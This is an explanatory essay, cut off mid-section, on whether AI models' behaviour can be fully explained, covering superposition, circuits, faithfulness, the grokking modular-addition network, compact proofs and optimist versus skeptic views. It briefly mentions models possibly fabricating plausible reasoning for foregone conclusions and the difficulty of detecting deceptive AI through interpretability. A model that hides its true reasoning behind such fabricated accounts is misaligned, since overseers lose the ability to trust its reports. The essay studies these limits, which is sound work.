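# Can the behaviour of AI models be fully explained to humans?

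## What a full explanation of a model's behaviour would be

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain, in terms people can follow, how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. Engineers choose the general form of the function, and an automatic procedure called training gradually adjusts the constants until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have billions of these constants. Their basic training task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text, and in the process they learn to translate, summarise and write computer code, using procedures that no engineer wrote down.

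The developers of these systems therefore cannot explain in much detail how the systems work. Anthropic, which develops Claude, acknowledged in March 2025 that it did not understand how its models do most of the things they do. The introduction to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its interpretability team publishes research, says that nobody really knows how large language models work internally. Some researchers expect more analysis to close this gap, some think part of it will never close, and some doubt that a full explanation is the right goal. They often mean different things by "full explanation", so the term should be defined before their arguments are compared.

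### The parts of a network

Researchers call the adjustable constants weights, or parameters, and these stay fixed once training ends. The network consists of simple units arranged in layers. A unit takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through another simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The unit's final output is its activation. Unlike the weights, activations vary with the input. A neuron is a unit in a hidden layer, meaning a layer between the input and the output.

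A feature is a property of the input, or a variable computed from it, that the model represents and uses to produce its output. For example, one feature might be that a passage is in French. There is no settled definition, however. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but then "cat plus car" would qualify as readily as "cat". They also considered counting only properties that people understand, but objected that a protein-folding program such as AlphaFold might discover a chemical structure that nobody initially understands. They settled, loosely, on properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. Defining features as properties people understand is useless for asking whether people can understand every feature, because it makes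 the answer yes by definition.

Experiments can check whether a model "represents and uses" a property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions for this from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The model's activations must carry information about the property. The model must rely on that information, so that deleting it makes performance worse. Finally, an experimenter must be able to insert the information where it does not belong and cause a predictable mistake, such as making the model treat an English sentence as French.

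A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) describes a clear example of a circuit in small ones that add three-digit numbers. The schoolbook method of addition has four steps: add the digits in each column, check which sums reach ten, work out where a carried one has to go, and add it. In the transformers with two layers, a particular part of the architecture performs each step.

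It would be convenient if every feature had its own neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic instead, which means that they respond to several things that seem unrelated to people. The superposition hypothesis offers a reason: a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the model needs three features: the text is in French, it contains a date, it is computer code. Treat the two activations as coordinates on a sheet of paper, allow negative values, and give each feature an arrow of length one, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

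- French: (1, 0)
- date: (−0.5, 0.87)
- code: (−0.5, −0.87)

A French passage with no date and no code produces the activations (1, 0). To recover a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow and adds the results. This gives 1 for French and −0.5 each for date and code, and a ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zeros. Two neurons can therefore carry three features without loss when only one is present at a time. A French passage with a date gives (0.5, 0.87), and both features come out at half strength. If all three features are present, the arrows cancel and none of them comes out. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It does little harm when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together.

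Experiments by Elhage and colleagues support this for tiny networks. They trained networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five features were active most of the time, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the networks kept four, arranged in two opposed pairs. At 90 per cent, they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers can represent far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. But sharing neurons among features makes each neuron harder to interpret. In the example above, the first neuron reacts to French, dates and code, so someone watching it alone would struggle to say what it is for.

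A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to try to undo the mixing by rewriting a model's activations as a short list of active features. In the example, it would expand the two activations into three numbers, most of them zero, and rebuild the original two from those. For the French passage, its output would show only that slot 1 is on. Somebody has to look at the inputs that switch slot 1 on to label it "French". Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method also assumes that features are rarely active and lie along straight directions. Researchers dispute whether language models need such treatment. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of an autoencoder.

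### Which level is missing

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a "strange science". Researchers who hold a network's weights can read every number in it exactly, repeat any experiment with identical results, and change any activation halfway through a computation to see what follows, while biologists work with imperfect instruments and animals that never behave quite the same way twice. Yet this access has not produced a matching understanding of the network. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, by the amateur researcher Henry (2026), gives a small-scale precedent from biology. Scientists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

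One kind of complete explanation is always available, because a computer can print every multiplication and addition it performs to turn an input into an output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that this printout is even a formal proof that the input yields that output, but that it is typically neither concise nor illuminating. The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008) makes a similar point about simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quoting an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody would find the temperature or the turbulence by reading it.

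The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard account of what such a record leaves out. In 1982 he proposed that people can understand an information-processing system at three levels. He illustrated the top level with a cash register. Shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever the order of the items, and the rules of arithmetic capture that expectation.

| Level | Question | Cash register | Language model |
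|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (Marr's "computational" level) | What problem does the system solve? | Adding prices | Predicting the next token |
| Algorithm | With what representations and steps? | For instance, column by column with carrying | Mostly unknown |
| Implementation | What carries the steps out? | Gears or a chip | Matrix multiplications with known weights |

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, argue that the best place to start explaining a language model is its goal, because people wrote down the training objective. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where commonness shouldn't matter. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but 17 per cent of the time when it was 29, presumably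 because people write "30" more often. The training objective explains this error without any need to look inside the model, but it doesn't explain how GPT-4 counts.

The top level is less settled than it looks in the table. The training objective describes the process that produced the network, and a network that predicts text well may be solving any number of smaller problems along the way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want explanations at the level of the goal as well as the algorithm. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) similarly warns that the middle row can be filled in trivially, by declaring that the lists of activations are the representations and that running the network is the algorithm. This doesn't explain which properties those lists stand for or what the network does with them.

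### Two ways to be faithful to a model

A proposed explanation can be faithful to a model in two ways. Behavioural faithfulness is how well the explanation predicts the model's outputs. Explanatory faithfulness is how closely its intermediate steps also match the model's own.

A machine could add 47 and 38 by column, adding 7 and 8 to get 15, writing 5 and carrying 1, then adding 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, which gives 85. It could also round 38 up to 40, add to get 87, and subtract 2. The two procedures give the same answer for every pair of whole numbers, so an observer can't tell from the answers alone which one the machine uses, however many sums they check. If the machine carries, an explanation based on rounding matches all its answers but is wrong about how it reaches them. The difference shows when someone interferes with the machine's internal steps. If they block the carried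 1, the machine answers 75, an error that the rounding explanation can't account for.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the stricter standard in terms of activations. Let *D* be a range of inputs, *x*ᵢ the model's activations at layer *i*, and *s*ᵢ the values the explanation gives for the same layer. The explanation is explanatorily faithful over *D* to the extent that *s*ᵢ closely matches *x*ᵢ at each layer. Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the inputs in *D*. For example, an explanation that fits three-digit sums may fail on longer ones.

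Chatbots that write out their reasoning raise the same issue. The written reasoning may lead to exactly the answer the model gives, but Anthropic lists as an open question whether the text records the model's actual steps or the model is "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

### What access to a feature can mean

Claims that people can or cannot "access" what a model represents run together at least four abilities.

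The least demanding kind of access is reading the feature's numbers. Anyone with the weights and the right direction in activation space can do this, even if they don't know what the numbers mean. An unlabelled latent in a sparse autoencoder gives only this kind of access.

Predicting whether a feature will be active on a new input, without running the model, is more demanding. People might learn to do this from examples without being able to say which cues they use. Interpretability researchers often work in the opposite direction. They train a probe, a small classifier that guesses a property from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A probe can only test for properties that somebody has already thought of. Davies and Khakzar add that a powerful probe may memorise its task, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe and not the model.

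Stating what the feature is means putting the property into words, and an accurate description can quickly prove useful. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* discusses CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem, and highlighting the label as the important part of the picture did not explain why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. Describing the neurons this way made the mistake easy to explain, along with similar ones that nobody had yet tested.

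Using the concept oneself is another separate ability. A music student can recite the definition of a minor seventh but still fail to recognise one by ear or use one in a tune. Similarly, a chemist might accept a correct description of some feature in a protein model but be unable to reason with it in the lab. So evidence that people can do one of these four things is weak evidence that they can do the other three.

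### What "fully" can mean

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required the people overseeing a high-risk system to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of it, a phrase that Kästner and Crook quote with approval. Read closely, the phrase requires overseers to know what the system can and cannot do, but not to follow the steps it takes. Other uses of "fully" do require following those steps, so whether a full explanation is possible depends on which use is meant.

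A full explanation of a model's behaviour might have to cover anything a user could type, which is a much bigger job than explaining why the model gave one answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of ten tokens, so nobody could explain them all case by case. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, a purely behavioural account has to leave out large regions of the possible inputs or lump them together, and in both cases it is unreliable for predicting what the model will do with unfamiliar inputs. Looking for mechanisms is appealing in large part because one mechanism can govern cases that nobody has tried.

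Full understanding can also mean following every step. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a strict version in which a person must be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A network with ten billion weights performs roughly ten billion multiplications for each token, which would take a person more than 300 years at one per second. Much simpler models, such as long lists of rules and deep decision trees, also fail this standard, so the problem is not unique to neural networks. Lipton distinguishes this standard from the requirement that each part of a model, down to the single parameter and calculation, have an intuitive explanation. If the parts make sense separately, people can reason about a model without holding all of it in their heads, as Elhage and colleagues remark.

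A full explanation would also need to cover more than one level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that learn clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Earlier analyses disagreed about whether different networks learn the same solution. The paper argues that the networks' circuits differ but one abstract algorithm describes them all, and that much of the confusion came from not separating these levels. Both descriptions are true, but each leaves something out, and knowing the circuits doesn't automatically reveal the algorithm. The paper places the shared algorithm at Marr's computational level, while others would have placed it at the algorithmic level, so the boundaries between levels are partly a matter of judgement.

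Finally, how good an explanation is depends on the concepts its audience already has, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress. A proof that satisfies a mathematician explains nothing to most people, but few would conclude that the theorem is beyond human understanding. "Humans can understand this model" might mean that one specialist can after years of study, that a team can if each member understands a part, or that any interested adult can. Most of modern science does not meet the last of these standards.

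### Epistemic opacity

Writing about computer simulations, the philosopher Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person *X* at a time *t* if *X* does not know at *t* all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Such opacity is common and can often be removed. For example, how a bindery puts a book together is opaque to most readers until they look it up. Humphreys therefore added a stronger notion, calling a process essentially epistemically opaque to *X* if *X*'s nature makes it impossible for *X* to know all of those elements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) treats this as a different kind of opacity because it does not depend on anyone's circumstances and holds for every being with the same nature. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque because the calculations are too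 fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) objects that the definition leaves unclear which elements are relevant. Scientists can know all the elements of a simulation if it is divided into a few large stages, and then it is not opaque. Nobody can know them all if they are single additions, but it is doubtful that each addition is relevant. Humphreys's own article adds to the doubt by allowing that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to a simulation's equations. This suggests that the obstacle was the state of mathematics as much as the nature of human beings. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

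The same dilemma applies to neural networks. At the level of individual multiplications, a large network is essentially opaque to people, because nobody lives long enough to follow them all. Few researchers who hope to explain these models would dispute that or be much troubled by it. They are betting that the relevant elements are features and circuits. If people could come to know all the features and circuits that matter, language models would be opaque only in the ordinary way, which can be overcome. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the conjecture that people could come to know them "explanatory optimism". They use "alien concept" for a concept that matters to the model's computation but that nobody could make understandable to humans.

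## The view that enough analysis will explain everything

Optimists about interpretability claim that there is something inside a large model to understand, and that people could come to understand it, even if nobody does today. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state both claims carefully but argue only for the first.

### Why a trained network should contain an explanation

Their argument begins with generalisation, a model's ability to do well on examples that were not in its training data. A network that had only stored its training examples would have no basis for handling a new one. To generalise, a network has to use regularities that the old and new examples share.

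Ayonrinde and Jaburi define such structure as compressibility. A system has structure if a description of the process behind it takes fewer bits than a list of the observations. A day's record of a swinging pendulum might contain a million positions, but an equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce them all. Random noise has no description shorter than the noise itself. The natural world is full of structure, some of which carries over into training data, and a network that succeeds on unseen data must have learned part of it.

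They conclude that the learned structure is itself an explanation of the network's answers. They use "ur-explanation" for the idealised version of this structure over a given range of inputs. If they are right, there is a fact about the model for researchers to uncover, so researchers don't have to invent a plausible story. The ur-explanation would then be what a faithful explanation has to match.

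The argument has limits, and its proponents concede the main ones. A network may have memorised some answers, or may rely on faulty rules of thumb, and for those inputs the ur-explanation could be little better than a long list. A shorter description can also be harder to understand, just as a zip file is much harder to read than the original document. So the argument gives a reason to think that a compact description exists, but not that people could make sense of it.

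### Strong and weak optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe what is still missing by comparing two sets, the concepts that the machine can understand (*C*ₘ) and the concepts that humans can understand (*C*ₕ). If *C*ₘ lies inside *C*ₕ, people can immediately understand every concept the machine uses. Otherwise, the machine has some concepts that people do not, and these form the set *C*ₘ \ *C*ₕ.

An optimist can accept a large remainder, because people might acquire many of these concepts through effort, translation or good teaching. The alien concepts, *C*ₐ, are the part of the remainder that people could never learn. Finding that a model has a concept nobody recognises is therefore weak evidence against optimism, unless a critic can also show that people could not learn it.

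The principle of explanatory optimism comes in two strengths:

- **Strong:** everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence is human-understandable.
- **Weak:** most of what is important is.

Both versions apply only to intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of such a class to future work. Without that definition, it is hard to say which AI systems the principle covers. The word "most" is also imprecise. They suggest measuring it by the share of variation in the model's behaviour that an explanation accounts for, but an explanation could account for 99 per cent of the variation and still leave out the model's most dangerous behaviour.

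They offer the principle as a conjecture and say they give no arguments for its truth. But they argue that interpretability needs at least the weak form, because researchers could make little progress on a model if they couldn't understand most of its concepts. That makes the conjecture worth investigating, but it isn't evidence that the conjecture is true.

### Following every step and understanding the whole

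The closest thing to an argument for this view is one that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the physicist David Deutsch's 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. In the theory of computation, a universal machine can simulate any other computer if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch suggests that explanation may work the same way, so that a mind that is universal in this sense could understand anything that another such mind understands. People are slow and forgetful compared with a computer, but notes, tools and patience can make up for that. On this view, a more powerful AI would be faster and remember more than people, but it would not be capable of a kind of thought that they lack.

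The analogy is weaker than it looks, because carrying out a computation doesn't require understanding it. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can run any computer program by hand, so people are universal in Turing's sense. But someone who worked through a chess program this way would end up with a good move and no idea why it was good. The optimist must also assume that every important computation has an explanation short enough to grasp, in concepts that people can learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include this condition when they say that people could understand such systems *if* they had "good, concise explanations".

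Following each step can still lead to understanding the whole. Students who follow a proof line by line often come to see ten lines as a single step, and then a whole page as one idea. This works when the steps group into units that are worth naming and recur elsewhere. Researchers have to examine neural networks to find out whether their steps group in this way.

### The network that learned to add

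The best-known success is the analysis of a small transformer by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The model has a single layer with 512 neurons and roughly 226,000 weights. Given two whole numbers from 0 to 112, it must add them and output the remainder after dividing by 113. For 50 and 80, the answer is 130 − 113 = 17. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

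They found that the network places the numbers around a circle and turns addition into rotation. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, it represents *a* by the cosine and sine of the angle 2π*ka*/113, and does the same for *b*. It then combines these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, 2π*k*(*a*+*b*)/113. School trigonometry says how:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

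Finally, it gives every candidate answer *c* a score and outputs the candidate with the highest one. The score is a weighted sum, over a few frequencies, of terms of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns, which here means that 113 divides *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*). Because 113 is prime and *k* is smaller than 113, this happens only if 113 divides *a* + *b* − *c*. The right answer is the only candidate from 0 to 112 that satisfies this condition.

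In principle one frequency would be enough, but the margin would be tiny. With *k* = 14, a candidate that is off by 8 moves the angle by 112/113 of a turn, which is almost a full turn, so its term is 0.998. The network uses five frequencies, and a wrong answer that does well on one of them usually does badly on another. For 50 + 80, with all five given equal weight, the terms are:

| Frequency *k* | *c* = 17 (correct) | *c* = 25 | *c* = 33 |
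|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and its mirror image, 1, and the correct answer beats both by a wide margin. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* later proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which explains why a few are enough.

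Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. In the weights, they found waves of significant strength at only six frequencies in the network's representation of its inputs, and the later parts of the network used five of these. They fitted the sum of cosines to the network's scores for all 113³ combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*, and it accounted for 95 per cent of the variation. A simple formula in a single frequency captured over 85 per cent of the variation in each of 433 of the 512 neurons. When they replaced those neurons with the formulas, accuracy did not change.

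The researchers' most persuasive tests interfered with the computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while deleting everything else cut its error measure by 70 per cent. The unexplained part therefore seems to have been mostly noise, because if it had contained another method that they had missed, removing it should have made the network worse.

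An explanation, unlike a printout, should also help answer other questions, and this one solved a puzzle about training. Networks of this kind first memorise their training examples and then, after about 10,000 passes through the data, suddenly begin to get new sums right, which is called grokking. Because they knew which frequencies to watch, Nanda and colleagues could see the circular method forming gradually, long before the jump. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers.

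### What later work corrected

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) called the algorithm "completely understandable" and argued that it extended to other operations, such as combining two reorderings of a list. Both claims have been challenged. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports that another group analysed networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and found a different mechanism.

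The original explanation was also incomplete, because it described what went into the layer of neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that earlier researchers had covered this step by running the layer on every possible input. Yip and colleagues don't count the resulting list of outputs as any understanding of how the layer works.

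Yip and colleagues filled this gap for a closely related network, one that adds modulo 59. They found that each neuron acts like one thin rectangle under a curve. When the next step adds the neurons' outputs, the sum approximates the area under the curve, which is proportional to the cosine that the method needs. This explanation let them put a limit on the layer's errors from the weights alone, without trying every input.

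Researchers also revised the rotation step. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some very similar networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, and its direction gives the answer. The method fails when the two points are nearly opposite each other, because their average falls close to the centre, where directions are hard to tell apart. Using several circles corrects most of these errors. One network got 33 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of trained networks and concluded that the two supposed types are nearly the same, and that the original angle-adding circuit does not arise naturally in practice.

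The sum-of-cosines description has largely held up, but the account of how the network arrives at that sum has changed more than once. An optimist can fairly reply that science normally works this way, and that people could understand every correction. But it took several research groups years to get this far with a network that does one kind of addition.

### How far the success has scaled

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) applied the approach in *Arithmetic in the Wild* to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with about 35,000 times as many weights. They asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. The results from the small networks suggest that Llama, which stores the months in a circle, might find the answer by rotating around a 12-month clock.

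The model numbers the months, adds 6 and 8 to get 14 with the same machinery it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying the relevant activations from a question about months into an unrelated addition problem. In over 60 per cent of cases the model then output the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never output a month.

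Researchers traced the model's addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in one layer. Switching these off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent. When they switched off all the other neurons in that layer instead, accuracy fell only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form groups that respond to the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Two of them, for example, track whether the sum is odd or even.

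This is good evidence that researchers can find understandable parts in a model of realistic size, and that waves and circles remain useful concepts there. But the finding covers only a small piece of the model. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how Llama turns 14 into February, they suspect they missed some neurons that handle large numbers, and they don't assume that other models work the same way. When they tried to steer the model's answers through the wave features, they had to set them to ten times their normal strength, which suggests that other parts of the computation also matter.

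Arithmetic is also a favourable test. Mathematicians worked out trigonometry and the theory of waves long before anyone looked for them in a network, so the concepts were already in *C*ₕ. Success on arithmetic is weak evidence that analysis will work on tasks for which people have no theory, such as judging whether a paragraph sounds sincere. Alien concepts seem most likely in those tasks.

### Who expects a full explanation, and when

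Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the most prominent optimist. His essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) gave the field a goal and a rough timetable. In a passage that Reece (2025) quotes, he describes years of work towards a kind of MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". In the extract in EDRM's *Dario Amodei Warns of the Danger of Black Box AI* (2025), he imagines developers scanning a model, treating the problem and scanning again, as doctors do with patients.

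The forecasts associated with this view are more modest than the phrase "fully reveal". Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, ZME Science reports in *We Don't Know How AI Works*. Detecting a problem requires much less than explaining a model, just as a scan can show a tumour without showing what caused it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, cites Amodei's estimate of five to ten years for a reliable understanding of models' internals, which would mean 2030 to 2035.

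Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, bases his optimism on what researchers have already done. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, he says researchers have understood chunks of neural networks well enough to write the weights by hand. This is a demanding test, since weights based on a vague or mistaken account wouldn't work. But understanding the chunks may not add up to understanding a whole model.

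*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. The comparison is fair about access. But people built only the training procedure, not the solution it found, and biologists have not yet fully explained any animal.

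Some researchers now expect less from interpretability. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues against its author's earlier view that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges the turn towards more pragmatic work but defends the original aim of fully understanding how networks work, citing steady progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the answer, is also confident. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* presents the open question as whether the tools will arrive before superintelligent models are in wide use.

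All of these hopes are limited by a shortage of labour. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain one tiny network, and concluded that automation seemed necessary for larger ones. Many optimists now expect AI agents to do this work by proposing what each part of a model does, running experiments and discarding the guesses that fail. This could end the shortage, but it would not show that *C*ₐ is empty, because an agent might find a correct and compact explanation of another model that no person could follow.

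## The view that a full explanation is beyond human reach

Some researchers doubt that people will ever fully explain a large model, even with better tools or more labour. Nobody can follow every multiplication, as Humphreys's notion of essential opacity implies, but these researchers also doubt that people could ever get a complete account in terms of features and circuits. Their reasons concern the size of the models, the nature of skill, computations that have no shortcut, and the difficulty of searching for explanations. These arguments are separate and support conclusions of different strengths.

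### A terabyte in a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers want a description detailed enough to capture a huge model yet short enough for a person to work with, and that these aims conflict. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a paragraph fills about a kilobyte, a billion times less. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, engineers might not have needed such a large model in the first place. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who made a similar point in 2018 about software that spots pedestrians in pictures. He said that if there were simple rules for doing this, somebody would have solved the problem long ago.

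A summary can still describe a model's main patterns of behaviour, but Hendrycks and Hiscott object that it leaves out the edge cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers, and those are often the situations in which a system does harm. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, adds that the problem gets worse as models grow. Explanations can't get much longer without overwhelming people, so they have to leave out more of a larger model.

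One objection is that limiting an explanation to a paragraph is arbitrary. Medicine doesn't fit into a paragraph either, and doctors understand it through textbooks and specialisation. A terabyte of plain text would fill about a million long books, more than any team could read, but much of a language model's file probably stores facts such as capitals and birthdays. A list of facts, like a phone book, can be very long without being hard to understand.

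A model can have a short explanation without being needlessly large, because it may need its size in order to learn. Sarkar describes the "lottery ticket hypothesis", according to which a large network contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. On this hypothesis, large networks do better because they are more likely to contain a lucky starting arrangement. The addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed has many weights, but it uses a method that fits on one line.

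These replies do not answer the objection about edge cases. Researchers can measure how much accuracy an explanation loses as it gets shorter, and they have done so in small networks.

### How accuracy falls as explanations get shorter

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measured the trade-off by turning explanations into proofs. Someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it works without testing it on every input, and better understanding should allow a shorter proof.

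Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single layer, which contained no neurons, only attention, the mechanism that determines how much one position in a sequence draws on each of the others. On average the models got 99.92 per cent of sequences right, and all of them used much the same method. Attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, and the model then copies whatever it attends to. Given 12, 40, 9 and 38, its attention to 40 is about twelve times its attention to 38, so it outputs 40.

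Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument that the program can never report a figure above a model's true accuracy. Running the program on a model's weights therefore gives a guaranteed minimum. Gross and colleagues measured the length of the proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible sequences and finds its exact accuracy. At the other extreme, an empty proof guarantees an accuracy of at least zero. They designed 102 proof strategies in all, including these:

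| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Try only simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also simplify the weight matrices | 2 million | 61.0% | 8,000 |

The second proof uses the fact that, in this type of network, a model that is right on certain related sequences with at most three different numbers must also be right on the full sequence. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next reduction shortens the proof only sixteenfold and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. For these models, then, a drastically shorter account can still be accurate, but the last reductions in length sacrifice much more accuracy.

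The "unexplained dimensions" are the free parameters that someone who accepted all of the explanation's assumptions would still have to measure. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer of them, which suggests that shortening a proof takes understanding. The parts that were hard to shorten tended to be ones the researchers didn't understand, such as how the weights carry out the copying. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

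A failed attempt to prove a useful guarantee about a network supports the size argument better than the file sizes do. An explanation leaves a small, patternless remainder of each part of a network unexplained. These remainders do little damage in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, part of a network's reliability would have no explanation much shorter than the calculation itself.

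However, proof is a stricter standard than explanation. An engineer can explain why a bridge stands without proving that no combination of gusts could bring it down. Gross and colleagues themselves suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

### From toy proofs to language models

Compact proofs can also settle disputes between explanations, such as the one over how networks combine reorderings of a list. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both sides had missed and tried to turn each account into a proof. For reorderings of five objects, their account gave a guarantee three times faster than trying every input, but the guaranteed accuracy reached 95 per cent for only 45 per cent of the networks. The earlier accounts alone gave no useful guarantee.

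Yip and colleagues aimed for the shortest proof they thought possible. Checking their guarantee for the neurons in an addition network takes little more computation than reading each weight once. Their explanation also held for another 150 networks.

In all these studies, researchers had to write the proof by hand for one task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) sets out a way to automate the work with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to rebuild the activations of many layers at once. The proof goes through the network layer by layer and keeps track of how far the rebuilt activations could be from the real ones:

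error after layer *l* ≤ *K*ₗ × (error after layer *l* − 1) + new error at layer *l*

Here *K*ₗ is the largest factor by which layer *l* can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer could double a difference, a small error in the first layer might be 1,024 times as large ten layers later. This is the problem of compounding noise again, and it gets worse as the number of layers grows.

The experiments used a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. They produced useful guarantees for single layers of neurons but none for the whole model. Using the crosscoder's version of the activations preserved over 90 per cent of what the neurons contribute to performance in the first layer, but only 13 per cent in the last.

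Part of the problem was that many features acted on each neuron at once, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for such overlaps. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of what the full set of features achieved, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty. Better methods can evidently shorten explanations, but nobody yet has a compact guarantee for even a small language model.

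### Explaining one answer at a time

For larger models, researchers have mostly settled for explaining particular answers or narrow tasks, and even this is laborious. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, researchers identified a group of components that seemed to handle one task, but the components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

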